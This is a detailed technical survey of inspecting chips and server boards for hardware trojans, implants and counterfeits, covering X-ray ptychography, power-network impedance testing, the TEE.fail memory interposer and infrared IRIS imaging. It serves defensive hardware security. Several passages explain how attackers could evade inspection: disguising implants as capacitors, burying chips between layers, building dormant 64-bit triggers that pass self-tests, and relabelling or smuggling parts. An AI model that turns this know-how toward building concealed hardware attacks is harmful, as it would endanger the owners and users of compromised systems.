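The 2019 experiment kept the chip in one piece, but only as a bare die with most of its silicon removed. The X-rays it used penetrate about 30 µm of silicon before their intensity falls to roughly a third. At a 61° tilt, they would have to cross 620 µm of silicon in a die 300 µm thick, and about one photon in a billion would get through. Polishing the die to 20 µm let enough X-rays through but made the die fragile, and Deng and colleagues point out that thinning a chip also makes it harder to cool during later tests. The detailed scan covered only 0.02% of the die, and the overview scan covered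 1.4%.

Higher-energy X-rays can pass through a die at its full thickness. Deng and colleagues used 10 keV X-rays at Argonne National Laboratory's synchrotron to image a 65 nm chip through all 300 µm of its silicon. They had removed the chip from its package but not otherwise prepared it. The image showed circuit details, along with stripes caused partly by scratches on the back of the silicon. Polishing away 60 µm removed the stripes. Their sharpest image, with a resolution of about 11 nm, came from a memory chip whose upper layers they had ground off.

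These were flat images, with all the wiring layers on top of each other. Separating the layers would require tilting and turning the chip. At 10 keV and the PSI angle, a little under 1% of the X-rays would get through a 300 µm die, so the scan would be possible but slow. But a millimetre-thick copper lid stops 10 keV X-rays completely, so nobody could scan a packaged data-centre processor this way without taking the lid off, let alone one on a board.

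Recent work still relies on thinning. *BeST* (2026) reports exposing the die of a common 40 nm microcontroller, thinning it from the back, and then scanning part of it at the PETRA III synchrotron in Hamburg. The scan used 12.4 keV X-rays and had voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 8.8 nm wide.

### Radiation and working transistors

X-rays knock electrons loose in a chip's insulating layers. Many of the electrons escape, but positive charge stays behind. This charge changes the voltage at which nearby transistors switch and lets current leak through transistors that should be off. The damage builds up with the dose, which is measured in gray (Gy), or joules of absorbed energy per kilogram.

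Deng and colleagues used 2,600 photons per square nanometre. With textbook values for absorption in silicon, this gives a dose of about 14 million gray, or 2 million if the beam crosses 240 µm of silicon before it reaches the circuits. Ordinary commercial chips often start to drift out of specification at a few hundred gray, although modern ones with thinner insulation can tolerate more.

Engineers who build X-ray detectors have tested how much radiation specially designed chips can withstand. *X-ray analog pixel array detector for single synchrotron bunch time-resolved imaging* (2010) describes giving one chip 600,000 Gy over three days at −24 °C. The half of the chip that had been hardened against radiation kept working but leaked more current. Deng's scan would deliver between 3 and 23 times that dose, with well under a second of exposure at each point. Damage also depends on how quickly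 the dose is delivered. *Dose rate dependence of TID damage to 65 nm CMOS transistors* (2024), a study of chips for a particle detector at CERN, compares the damage from the same kind of X-ray dose at high and low rates.

Finer images need even more radiation, and the exposure rises as steeply as it does for small voids in vias. Doubling the resolution takes about 16 times the exposure, so an image at 4 nm would need around 400 times as much as one at 18 nm.

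Deng and colleagues argue that leaving the silicon thick preserves the option of testing a chip electrically after the scan, but they don't report such a test. Levi and Aeppli mention radiation only as something that can deform the sample and blur the image. Holler and colleagues add that whole dies deform less than isolated pillars and that software can correct for small movements. Both help protect the image, but neither protects the transistors. On present evidence, a buyer should assume that a high-resolution scan ruins the part of the chip it covers.

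### Scan time for a data-centre processor

The 2024 team reports a speed of 14,000 resolution elements a second, 170 times faster than earlier work, or about 2 billion elements over 40 hours. If each element is a cube 4 nm wide, together they fill 129 µm³, the volume of a cylinder 5 µm wide and 6.6 µm tall. This is about the size of the sample, and cubes half as wide would fill only an eighth of that volume, so it is safe to read a resolution element as a 4 nm cube.

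A 10 µm thick layer of wiring on an 800 mm² die has a volume of 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> nm³, or 1.25 × 10<sup>17</sup> of these cubes. Scanning them all at 14,000 a second would take about 280,000 years.

Some inspections don't need a resolution of 4 nm. The narrowest wires on a 3 nm chip repeat every 23 nm, so each wire and each gap is about 12 nm wide, and a resolution of 10 nm might be just enough. A scan at 10 nm would take 18,000 years if the instrument still covered 14,000 elements a second.

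Scans should get faster as X-ray sources improve. Physics Today reported in 2024 that an upgrade of the Swiss Light Source, due to finish in 2025, could in theory cut the 40-hour scan to one hour. Levi and Aeppli hope for a total speedup of 10,000 times. Holler and colleagues break that down into a factor of 100 from brighter synchrotrons, 10 from a wider range of X-ray energies, and 10 from mirrors that lose fewer photons than the current optics. The table applies both gains to the speeds the PSI team achieved, scaled up by area for the 2019 scans.

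| Scan | Resolution | 800 mm² at the speed achieved | 40 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 nm | 280,000 years | 7,100 years | 28 years |
| 2019, detailed | 19 nm | 4,400 years | 110 years | 5 months |
| 2019, overview | 500 nm | 30 years | 9 months | 27 hours |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes that the motors, detector and computers keep up with the beam and that the chip can withstand it. The full factor of 10,000 also can't go to both speed and resolution. Holler and colleagues calculate that it would allow a resolution of 2 nm in the same time as the 2019 scan, but scanning the same 40 µm circle would still take 60 hours.

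By Levi and Aeppli's own figures, the claim that entire chips can be mapped within hours is reasonable for the thick upper wiring but wrong for the layers where a trojan's gates would be. They say their machine can hold and scan an area 1.2 cm on a side at full resolution, but that this would be "impractical". At the 2019 speed, such a scan would take almost 800 years. Their estimate of under 30 hours for a one-square-centimetre chip assumes the full 10,000-fold gain and a resolution of 250 nm. A small standard cell on a 3 nm chip is 143 nm high, so a trojan the size of A2 would cover less than a pixel or two in such an image.

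Fonseca and colleagues say that foundries need failure analysis results in about a day. Completing a 4 nm scan of a large die in that time would require a hundred-million-fold improvement.

The method is much more practical for an engineer who already knows roughly where to look. According to Tom's Hardware, Baohua Niu of Intel told IEEE Spectrum that the X-ray images are four or five times less sharp than those from a transmission electron microscope. But they reach up to 5 µm deep, while the electron microscope shows a slice 10 to 30 nm thick, so an engineer is less likely to cut in the wrong place. A customer worried about one critical circuit, such as a random-number generator, could similarly use the method on a chip they are willing to destroy.

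### Getting more out of each hour

Several groups are trying to speed up scanning without waiting for brighter beams. *X-ray multibeam ptychography at up to 20 keV* (2024) describes splitting a beam into as many as 12, each with a different structure so that software can separate their overlapping diffraction patterns. The resolution on a test pattern was 35 nm, compared with 34 nm for a single beam, and the researchers also scanned a microchip with 12 beams at once. This could make scans up to 12 times faster, which is useful but small compared with the numbers in the table.

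Aidukas and colleagues want to exploit the flat layers and mostly straight edges of chips. An instrument could collect less data from directions that add little information, which would save time and reduce the radiation dose. Holler and colleagues suggest going further by giving the reconstruction software the design files, or a model that has learned what chips normally look like, so that it needs fewer views.

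Using the design files to reconstruct the image is risky when the purpose is to find a trojan. Where measurements are sparse, the software fills the gaps based on the original design, so it could remove an unauthorised wire as if it were noise. The problem is worst in the directions that laminography can't measure. In the 2023 paper on self-supervised reconstruction, the conventional method left the vertical structure ambiguous even with 2,000 views of a 16 nm chip. Software for security inspection would have to show which parts of an image come from measurements and which from prior knowledge.

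The newest idea is to let software decide where to scan. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *SYNAPS-I* (2026) describes a demonstration at the lab's synchrotron in which a program examined images as they came in, picked out interesting regions of a complex sample and scanned those at high resolution with no human involved. Argonne ran a related trial with an AI agent, first reported in October 2026. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026), researchers instructed the agent in ordinary language to find the boundary between two regions of a semiconductor chip. One model reconstructed the ptychographic images quickly enough to use during the scan, and another outlined the features in them. The agent then chose where to move the beam until it found the boundary. It could make routine adjustments itself and refer riskier ones to a person.

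The trial used a single chip, and MoveTheNeedle.news notes that Argonne has not compared the agent with an experienced operator or said how often it succeeds on other chips. A boundary between two regions is also a large, visible target. A trojan made of a few extra gates would not show up in the fast overview scan at 500 nm, so the agent would have to choose at random where to scan in detail. If those scans covered 1% of the die, they would have about a 1% chance of including a trojan that sits in one place.

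An agent would be more useful with the layout file, because it could first check areas that should contain only filler, or wires that carry keys. This would probably catch a careless attacker. An attacker who expects these checks could put the trojan elsewhere, since the contest on 7 nm layouts showed that design software can move existing cells to make room.

### X-ray microscopes for the laboratory

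There are few synchrotrons, and a government or company may not want to send its chips to one. NIST and Sandia National Laboratories have therefore been building an instrument that fits in an ordinary laboratory. *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits using a Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which resolved features 160 nm wide in a six-layer chip. Like Fonseca and colleagues' machine, it uses an electron microscope to create a tiny X-ray source on the chip. Superconducting sensors behind the chip measure the energy of each photon that arrives.

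The tabletop instrument does not need ptychography, because its small X-ray source casts a magnified shadow. But the source produces few X-rays, because a very narrow electron beam can carry only limited current. The imaging speed therefore depends on how many of the resulting photons the detector can catch and count. *A tabletop x-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (2022) reports on a detector with 1,000 sensors and plans for one with 3,000 sensors, each of which would be about 2.5 times faster.

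IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, has also funded work on fast chip imaging, through a programme called RAVEN. Such imaging would interest intelligence agencies because the images that reveal a trojan also reveal a competitor's or an adversary's design.

Fonseca and colleagues, whose newer machine resolves 75 to 80 nm, list other laboratory instruments. Some reach 100 to 150 nm on chips but need more destructive preparation, and others work without a vacuum at 300 to 600 nm. All of these are too coarse for the lower wiring of a current processor, but they could be useful for chips made on older processes, which are common in weapons, cars and industrial equipment.

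### What an X-ray image of the wiring leaves out

Even a complete scan at 4 nm would miss trojans made by changing the doping. Ptychography measures the electron density in each part of the chip. Silicon has 14 electrons per atom and phosphorus, a common n-type dopant, has 15. In the heavily doped regions that Becker and colleagues describe, with one added atom for every 242 of silicon, phosphorus changes the electron density by 0.03%. Boron, the usual p-type dopant, changes it by about 0.3%, and arsenic by 0.6%. Deng and colleagues put the accuracy of the technique at around 5%.

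Holler and colleagues suggest, but do not demonstrate, using the same microscope to detect X-ray fluorescence. An atom struck by an X-ray can emit another X-ray with an energy characteristic of its element, so a detector could in principle identify the dopants and distinguish n-type from p-type transistors. Boron would be especially difficult to detect because its X-rays have so little energy that less than a micrometre of silicon absorbs them.

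The images also don't show what data a chip stores. Flash memory holds data as small amounts of trapped charge, which hardly affect the electron density. Malicious firmware wouldn't change the wiring, and an X-ray dose of several million gray could well erase the firmware.

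## Implants and counterfeit parts on circuit boards, from 2018

An attacker can tamper with a server by adding a part to its circuit board, without altering any of its chips. On 4 October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had done this to servers from Supermicro, a Californian manufacturer. According to Fox Business' *Chinese spying microchips found in Apple, Amazon computers*, Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed intelligence and corporate sources. The operatives allegedly bribed or bluffed officials at subcontractors' factories into changing the board's design to make room for a spy chip.

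The trade publication DCD describes the alleged chips as the size of a grain of rice. Amazon supposedly found them while considering buying a company that used Supermicro servers, and Apple supposedly found one too. Fortune (2018) adds that the chips were said to let spies alter a server's operating system and control it remotely, and that some of the servers were in Defense Department data centres.

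Everyone named in the story denied it. Supermicro (2018) said it had never found such a chip or heard from a customer who had. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called for a retraction (Fleishman, 2018, *Apple Calls on Bloomberg to Retract Story*). Apple guessed that Bloomberg had confused the matter with an infected software driver that Apple found on one Supermicro server in 2016 (Data Center Knowledge, *AWS, Apple, Supermicro Attack Bloomberg’s Spy Chip Report*). The US Department of Homeland Security also disputed the report. Supermicro hired an investigations firm, Nardello & Co, which found no evidence for it. The audit covered both old and new boards (iMore, 2018, *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?*), but an audit like this could still miss boards altered for only a few customers.

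In February 2021, Bloomberg published a follow-up with more sources. *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (Schneier, 2021) quotes Bloomberg's claim that 14 former officials knew of federal scrutiny of Supermicro products, including an FBI investigation that began around 2012. The security firm Vumetric (2021) lists three incidents from the article. In 2010 the Defense Department found thousands of its computers sending data to China because of code hidden in their startup chips. In 2014 Intel found that hackers had breached it through a server that downloaded malware from a supplier's update site. In 2015 the FBI issued a warning to several companies. The first two incidents involved malicious code, which an attacker can install without adding a chip.

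Bloomberg quoted some people by name about added chips. According to Wccftech, security executive Mike Quinn said Air Force officials had briefed him about them. Mike Janke, of the firm DataTribe, told Bloomberg the FBI had briefed two companies he advised. Wccftech also quotes a security commentator who thinks a source misunderstood a general FBI briefing. Bloomberg now describes its 2018 article as having "captured only part of a larger chain of events" (quoted in Tsai, 2021, *The Long Hack*). In *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, Hackett (2021) was unconvinced.

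The main reason for doubt is that nobody appears to have shown an altered board in public, more than eight years after the first article. Gruber (2021) recalls that Michael Riley, one of the reporters, said in 2018 that physical evidence existed and that more details would be hard to hold back. US officials may well have investigated Supermicro, but the claim about spy chips remains unproven.

### Whether such an implant could work

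Theo Markettos, a hardware security researcher at Cambridge, examined the engineering of the reported attack in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*. The alleged target was the baseboard management controller, a small computer on a server board that lets administrators restart the machine or reinstall its software over a network. Bloomberg's illustrations showed a six-pin part, about 1 by 2 mm, between this controller and the memory chip that holds its firmware.

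Such a tiny chip couldn't hold much malicious software, but it might not need to. Markettos pointed out that the connection uses only four signal wires, which leaves two pins for power. The controller's firmware seemed to lack a check to reject altered code. A small change during startup could in principle make the controller load its software from somewhere else, and the controller could then read and write the server's main memory. Markettos thought the story plausible on these grounds, but was reasoning from an animation that may have been only an artist's idea.

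Engineers who commented on the article raised practical objections. One, who runs a computing cluster, said that well-run sites keep these controllers on an isolated network, so an implant couldn't reach the internet. Another said that a chip placed on the board's unused pads would either be unconnected or interfere with the genuine memory chip. Markettos replied that the attacker would have to change the board's wiring, which is what Bloomberg had alleged. Others asked why an attacker wouldn't install malicious firmware at the factory instead. Markettos answered that customers often replace the firmware, but an implant would survive the update.

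Researchers have since built working implants on simpler boards. For *PDNPulse* (2022), Zhu, Shan and colleagues had five copies of the Arduino Due, a hobbyist computer, made with three trojans each. One trojan leaked data through an indicator light, another erased the board's memory when it received a certain message, and the third crashed the system. All three used ordinary chips in small packages. The team also mentions an earlier attack that used a cheap microcontroller against a firewall. These examples show that board implants are possible, but they don't establish whether anyone put one in a Supermicro server.

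### Photographs and X-rays

A board is much easier to image than a die because its features are much larger. A photograph of a 300 mm square server board at 20 µm per pixel has 225 million pixels. An image of one layer of a large die at 10 nm per pixel has about 35,000 times as many. An implant measuring 1 by 2 mm would cover about 5,000 pixels in the photograph.

Factories already photograph boards after assembly to catch missing, misplaced or rotated parts. Software compares each photograph with one of a good board, or with the positions in the design files. An extra part is easy to flag, even if it looks like an ordinary capacitor. But genuine boards of the same model can differ. Zhu and colleagues bought seven new motherboards of one model and found that two production lines had used different transistors at the same position. Without a list of approved substitutes, an inspector will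 flag many good boards.

Photographs don't show the inner layers or the joints under large chips. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) recommends X-rays as part of a board maker's security checks and describes work on automating the analysis. An inspector would normally use laminography to image the layers of a flat board separately.

With pixels of 20 µm and a detector 2,000 pixels wide, each scan covers 40 mm, so the 300 mm board needs 64 scans. At 400 one-second exposures per scan, the whole board takes about seven hours. Ten exposures per scan would cut this to eleven minutes but blur the layers together. Seven hours is far too long to spend on every board on a production line, but reasonable for a few servers that will handle secrets.

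Software can then identify the copper in each layer, line it up with the layout, and check which pads connect to which. This is much easier than the same comparison for a chip, because a trace 100 µm wide is five pixels across and a board has perhaps ten or twenty layers of copper. The layout has to come from the designer, because if someone altered the factory's copy, as Bloomberg alleged, the board would match it. But factories also make legitimate changes, such as adding patches of copper to even out the plating, and the comparison has to account for these.

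Detection rates for this kind of X-ray comparison are hard to find, so it is unclear how often it would catch an implant in practice.

### Measuring the power network

Almost every active component on a board draws power, so an implant usually has to connect to the copper that supplies power, which changes the supply network's impedance. Zhu and colleagues measure that impedance on an unpowered board at 1,024 frequencies between 300 kHz and 3 GHz, using spring-loaded probes that cost about $20 each. They measure at several points and between each pair of points, so five points give 15 curves. Each sweep should take about a tenth of a second with their settings, so placing the probes probably takes most of the time.

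They compare the curves with those of genuine boards using the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one curve while a dog walks along the other, with neither going backwards. Genuine boards also differ slightly from one another, so the team suggests setting the alarm threshold three standard deviations above their average distance.

The team tested 76 boards of seven designs:

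| Board | Boards tested | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom two-layer board | 4, with implants switched on and off | Microcontroller or 1 Ω resistor | All detected, no false positives |
| Arduino Due | 5 genuine, 5 altered | Three small trojans | All detected, no false positives |
| PYNQ-Z1 | 3 genuine, 2 altered | Recycled main chip | All detected, no false positives |
| PYNQ-Z2 | 3 genuine, 2 altered | Recycled main chip | Errors at any single threshold |
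| MSI computer motherboard | 4 from one production line, 3 from another | A different transistor | All detected, no false positives |
| Intel network adapter | 3 genuine, 3 counterfeit | Cheaper parts | All detected, no false positives |
| Arduino Uno | 13 official, 26 from other makers | Different makers' parts | All detected, no false positives |

These are good results, but the samples are small. A method that catches only 55% of altered boards would still catch five out of five about one time in twenty. A perfect score here also means only that some threshold could separate the distances for genuine boards from those for altered ones. The team didn't fix a threshold and then test it on new boards.

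On the PYNQ-Z2, where the method failed, two of the genuine boards had main chips made in week 33 of 2020, and the third had one from week 21. The third board differed more from the other two than one of those two differed from a board with a recycled chip. The team suggests recording the normal curves for each batch, which requires genuine boards from every batch. A server maker could get these, but a customer would find it difficult.

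Accuracy also depends on where the inspector measures. On the Arduino Due, measuring at a single point gave 62 to 91% accuracy, while combining any four points gave 100%. Decoupling capacitors, which smooth the supply voltage, can hide a nearby implant. In a simulation with an implant among such capacitors, measuring at a single point elsewhere gave at most 52% accuracy, hardly better than guessing. Measuring between points on either side of the implant worked much better, but doubling the number of capacitors lowered accuracy again. A server board has many more capacitors than the simulated board.

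In another simulation, the method could detect a chip in a 2.6 by 2.9 mm package. The alleged Supermicro implant would have had about a quarter of that area. Zhu and colleagues say they can detect an added capacitance as low as 1.8 femtofarads, although the values they give for their reference chip work out to 45 femtofarads. Either figure would be impressive, but they simulated a simple two-layer board. They acknowledge that the method could miss an implant that has its own battery or takes power from a data line. The method isn't meant to find changes inside chips.

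Zhu and colleagues need genuine boards for comparison. Saadat Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024), in *Parasitic Circus*, tried to replace them with a simulation based on the design files. They used one board with 242 components and imitated tampering by adding capacitors to it. The supply network has resonances at frequencies

f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

where L is inductance and C is capacitance. An added part changes both and so moves the resonance. They simulated the board with different numbers of capacitors, then scored how far each measurement was from each simulation.

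Each simulation matched the configuration it described better than any other, though sometimes by a small margin. For the design with three capacitors, the correct board scored 30 and a board with one missing scored 33. The difference was small because the missing capacitor belonged to a different supply network from the one measured. Scores for correct boards ranged from 21 to 212, depending on the design. A threshold of 50 would reject half of the correct configurations, while a threshold of 250 would accept a board with two extra capacitors. An inspector would need a separate threshold for each design and would have to choose it without a genuine board to measure.

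The simulation also depends on knowing each part's parasitics, the small unintended resistance and inductance that every component has. Even manufacturers may not know these exactly. All the measurements came from one board, so they don't include the differences between boards that caused problems with the PYNQ-Z2. For now, the method could help an inspector decide which boards to X-ray, but a low score is weak evidence that a board is clean.

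### Hiding an implant from board inspection

An implant that replaces a legitimate part is harder to notice than one in an empty spot. If a chip has the casing of a capacitor and sits where the design calls for one, a photograph of the board will match the design. An X-ray should reveal the chip, because it lacks the stack of thin metal plates found inside a ceramic capacitor. But the inspector has to look inside every small part, and a server board has thousands.

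An attacker could also bury a chip between the board's layers, where no camera can see it. Silicon is nearly transparent to the X-rays needed to get through a thick board, so an inspector would have to look for the chip's metal contacts and the wires leading to it. These are tens of micrometres wide, which an ordinary X-ray machine can resolve, but large areas of copper or solder above could hide them.

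Boards largely lose their advantage when the implant is inside a legitimate package. A CT scan can still show an extra die next to the original one, and the equipment for this is getting cheaper. *Absorption and Phase-Contrast Microtomography Using Direct X-Ray Detection* (2026) describes using off-the-shelf camera sensors to make a three-dimensional X-ray image of a packaged chip. But if the attacker has replaced the original die with an altered one of the same size, the inspector must again look for a few gates among billions.

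### Counterfeit, recycled and relabelled chips

Counterfeit parts are usually easier to find than trojans because counterfeiters mostly want money. Some take used chips from discarded boards and sell them as new. Others sand the markings off a cheap or old chip and print those of a more expensive one, or copy a whole product. The counterfeit Intel network adapters in Zhu and colleagues' tests had the same layout as genuine ones but cheaper components, and the maker's name on one part lacked its usual embossing.

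SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes AS6171, a set of test methods for suspect electronic parts. A laboratory chooses tests according to how much harm a counterfeit could do and how trustworthy the supplier is. The main ones are:

| Test | What it can reveal | Does the part survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection, with a microscope | Sanded surfaces, new markings, reused pins | Usually |
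| X-ray fluorescence | The wrong metals in the pins or solder | Yes |
| X-ray imaging | A missing die, or one of the wrong size, and different wiring | Usually |
| Acoustic microscopy | Delamination from earlier use, traces of old markings | Usually |
| Electrical tests | The wrong function, speed or power use | Usually |
| Opening the package | The markings on the die itself | No |
| Design recovery | Differences in the circuit | No |

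The standard also includes chemical tests of the package material. Most of these tests work best when the laboratory has a genuine part for comparison or a large batch in which to look for outliers. They are good at detecting the wrong chip, but a genuine chip with a few altered gates would pass all of them except perhaps design recovery.

Testing is a substantial business. Read (2026) reports in *Quality Inspection Report for Electronic Components* that one company, White Horse Laboratories, completed more than 18,000 test operations in May 2026. Demand for testing is growing as AI data centres buy up memory. Smaller makers of phones and laptops now have to test for fake chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*.

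High prices have also attracted counterfeiters to the processors used for AI. The RTX 4090 is a gaming card that many people also use to run AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU* describes one that contained an older processor with new markings. Tom's Hardware also reports that another repair technician received four RTX 4090s and found that three were fake. It says the older die and its memory arrangement are similar enough to make the swap easy. Tom's Hardware's *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* describes a card that a shop owner found to have a plastic die. A speed test would expose the older processors, and the card with the plastic die wouldn't run at all.

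Smugglers do the opposite and try to make valuable hardware look worthless or absent. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* describes packages that pass export checks as low-end chips. Workshops in Shenzhen reportedly then heat them and pry off the high-bandwidth memory. An X-ray would show the memory stacks, but the inspector would have to know what the declared product should contain, because the packages are all alike and comparing them with one another would reveal nothing.

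In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accuse three people of diverting AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they set out thousands of non-working replicas for inspectors and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. The servers came from Supermicro, which is not charged, though its co-founder Wally Liaw is a defendant. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* adds that the company's own auditors had counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. One defendant has pleaded guilty, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third remains at large. Opening a sample of the servers or switching them on would have been a much better check than counting them.

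### Devices between a server and its memory

A buyer might hope to avoid all this through attestation, in which a chip signs a report about itself with a secret key. In the Nvidia forum thread *GPU authenticity*, a reply recommended attestation to someone who doubted that two H100 AI processors were new and genuine. The procedure also needs an Intel or AMD processor running in a protected mode, which encrypts data in memory to keep it from anyone who controls the server.

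In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access could defeat this protection. SecurityWeek describes one of the attacks, TEE.fail, by a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech. It uses an interposer, here a device placed between the processor and its memory. The memory encryption always scrambles the same data at the same address in the same way, which can reveal secrets. The team extracted cryptographic keys from the protected modes of Intel and AMD processors, including Intel's attestation keys, which sign a processor's reports about its own integrity. An attacker with such keys could also undermine the protected mode of Nvidia's AI processors.

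Intel confirms in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the work extends earlier attacks to its newer server processors, but it treats physical attacks of this kind as outside the protection's scope. AMD takes the same position and plans no fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Preventing the attacks would require changing the encryption hardware inside the processor, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for this is unrealistic.

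This is a strong reason to inspect boards, because a correctly signed report no longer rules out tampering. The device has to be installed between a memory module and its slot, so an inspector who opens the server and compares it with a photograph of a clean one should have a good chance of seeing it. But someone who has copied a key can remove the device and keep signing false reports, and a later inspection would find an ordinary board. The inspector would therefore have to check the server before it goes into use, then control who can open it.

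## Looking through the back of a chip with infrared light, lasers and magnetic sensors, from 2020

Inspecting a circuit board rarely reveals a change inside a chip that is supposed to be on it, and synchrotron X-rays are too slow and damaging to check a large die that will then be used. Infrared light is far cheaper, does not harm the transistors, and works on some chips while they are still soldered to their boards.

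### Why silicon lets infrared light through

Silicon absorbs photons with enough energy to free one of its electrons. This takes 1.12 electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of about 1,107 nm. Photons with longer wavelengths have too little energy, so they pass through. The change is gradual, and *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes silicon as going from opaque to transparent between 1,000 and 1,100 nm. At 1,000 nm, a piece 0.3 mm thick passes about 10% of the light.

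In older packages the circuits face up, fine wires connect them to the package, and opaque plastic covers everything. Many modern packages turn the die over. Solder joints on its front connect it to the package or board, and the bare silicon of its back faces up, which helps with cooling. This also makes inspection easier, because light from the back reaches the transistors and finest wires without first hitting the broad power wiring near the front.

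Infrared light has long waves, and no ordinary lens can separate details much smaller than

d = λ / (2·NA)

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. A good microscope lens with an NA of 0.71 and a 1,050 nm source can resolve about 0.74 µm. In air the NA can't exceed 1, so the limit is 0.53 µm.

According to Huang, a typical standard cell at 28 nm is 0.8 µm high, about the height of one resolvable spot, so each cell appears as a blur. On a 3 nm process, a small cell is 143 nm high and a simple gate might be about that wide. More than two dozen such gates would fit in a square 0.74 µm on a side.

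A silicon lens pressed against the chip resolves finer detail because light has a shorter wavelength inside silicon. Silicon's refractive index of about 3.5 lowers the resolution limit to 150 nm, roughly the size of a small cell in a 3 nm process. Failure analysis laboratories use these lenses, but the back of the chip must be well polished, and the lenses show only a small area at a time.

### Huang's IRIS method

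Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware designer, wanted people to be able to check the chips in their own devices. Laboratories already photographed chips from the back, but with microscopes such as Hamamatsu's Phemos-1000, which costs about a million dollars. Huang's method, IRIS (Infra-Red, In Situ), uses an ordinary digital camera.

Camera sensors are also made of silicon, so they respond weakly to light that silicon barely absorbs. At 1,000 nm a sensor has about a tenth of its peak sensitivity. Together with the light lost in the chip, this makes the image about 100 times dimmer than in visible light, but a brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds compensate. *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, a post on Huang's blog bunniestudios, describes a setup built around a $180 inspection camera. The user removes the camera's infrared-blocking filter and lights the chip with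 LEDs that emit at 1,050 to 1,070 nm. At shorter wavelengths, glare from the chip's outer surface obscures the image, and beyond 1,100 nm the camera hardly responds.

IRIS works on packages that leave the back of the die exposed, including the tiny ones common in phones and many of the flip-chip packages that hold processors. Plastic, paint and protective film block the view, and a rough back blurs it. According to bunniestudios' *Archive for the ‘IRIS’ Category* (2026), TSMC seems to start with lightly doped wafers, which are easy to see through, while Intel's seem to be heavily doped and scatter so much light that the image is mostly gray. Early experiments with a 1,064 nm laser gave better images of heavily doped chips.

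Most AI processors come from TSMC, so their silicon should be suitable. But an inspector would have to take off the heat sink, any lid and the thermal paste. In a stack of memory dies, the metal in the top die would hide most of what is below.

By 2024 Huang had automated the process with a machine that costs about €5,000, compared with less than €300 for a manual setup. The machine moves a microscope over the chip, focuses it, and changes the angle of two lamps. Changing the angle helps because features too small to resolve still scatter light differently when lit from different directions. Each image shows an area 0.8 mm wide, so a chip of a couple of dozen square millimetres takes a few hundred images. Software joins about 200 images in 10 to 15 minutes.

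bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* gives the speed as seconds per square millimetre. That seems a little optimistic, since each image takes between two and ten seconds to focus and there are about ten images per square millimetre. Even so, an 800 mm² die would take between four hours and a day. The 2019 X-ray overview scan had a similar resolution, and at its speed the same die would take 30 years, although X-rays also show the upper wiring.

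IRIS images of a 130 nm chip show individual gates clearly enough that software could count them, but on a 22 nm chip the smallest gates are only a few pixels across. Huang estimates that counting gates on the 22 nm chip could rule out additions larger than a couple of dozen flip-flops, the circuits that each store one bit. Huang judged this by looking at images, because the counting software was unfinished.

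### Pairing a coarse image with self-tests

Huang accepts that IRIS can't resolve a small trojan in a modern chip, but argues that it can make the chip's own tests trustworthy:

1. Engineers test the chip through its scan chains. This checks the wiring between gates, which IRIS shows poorly.
2. The test alone is weak evidence because a trojan could recognise it and supply the right answers.
3. Doing so takes extra gates, both to recognise the test and to work out what the unaltered circuit would have answered.
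4. An IRIS image limits how many extra gates the chip can have.
5. If faking the test would take more gates than that, a chip that passes both checks is probably sound.

The test has to become harder to fake as chips get denser. At 130 nm a simple scan may be enough, at 22 nm faking it should take dozens of gates, and on the most advanced processes it should take hundreds. Huang hopes to find a mathematical way to prove how many gates faking a given test would take. Manufacturers would also have to share their test patterns, which they normally keep secret, and leave the scan chains working. Many disable them before sale to stop attackers from reading out the chip's contents.

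The third step is the weakest, because a dormant trojan doesn't need to fake anything. A trigger that responds to only one 64-bit number stays inactive during a scan test unless the test loads that number. Such a trigger can be built from 63 two-input gates. A flip-flop is typically several times the size of one of these gates, so on a 22 nm chip the whole trigger could fit in the area of the couple of dozen flip-flops that IRIS can't rule out, and the trojan would pass both checks.

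Huang suggests running the scan at high speed and adding path delay measurements, mainly to force an attacker to keep the extra gates close together, which makes them easier to see. But process variation can hide the delay added by a trigger that only reads signals.

### Testing the argument on Huang's four levels of threat

A table in *IRIS*, bunnie's slides for a December 2024 talk, ranks trojans by how expensive the tools to detect them were before IRIS. It also shows how well each half of the method should work.

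| Level | Example | Earlier cost of tools | IRIS image | Self-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A different chip sold under a false label | Under $1,000 | Detects it | Usually detects it |
| 1 | A network chip with an added processor and memory | $1,000–10,000 | Detects it, given a reference image | May miss it |
| 2 | 10 to 100 extra logic cells in a processor | $10,000–100,000 | Likely at 130 nm, uncertain at 22 nm | Misses it if the trigger is rare enough |
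| 3 | Rewired encryption with no added gates | Over $1 million | Misses it | Should detect it |

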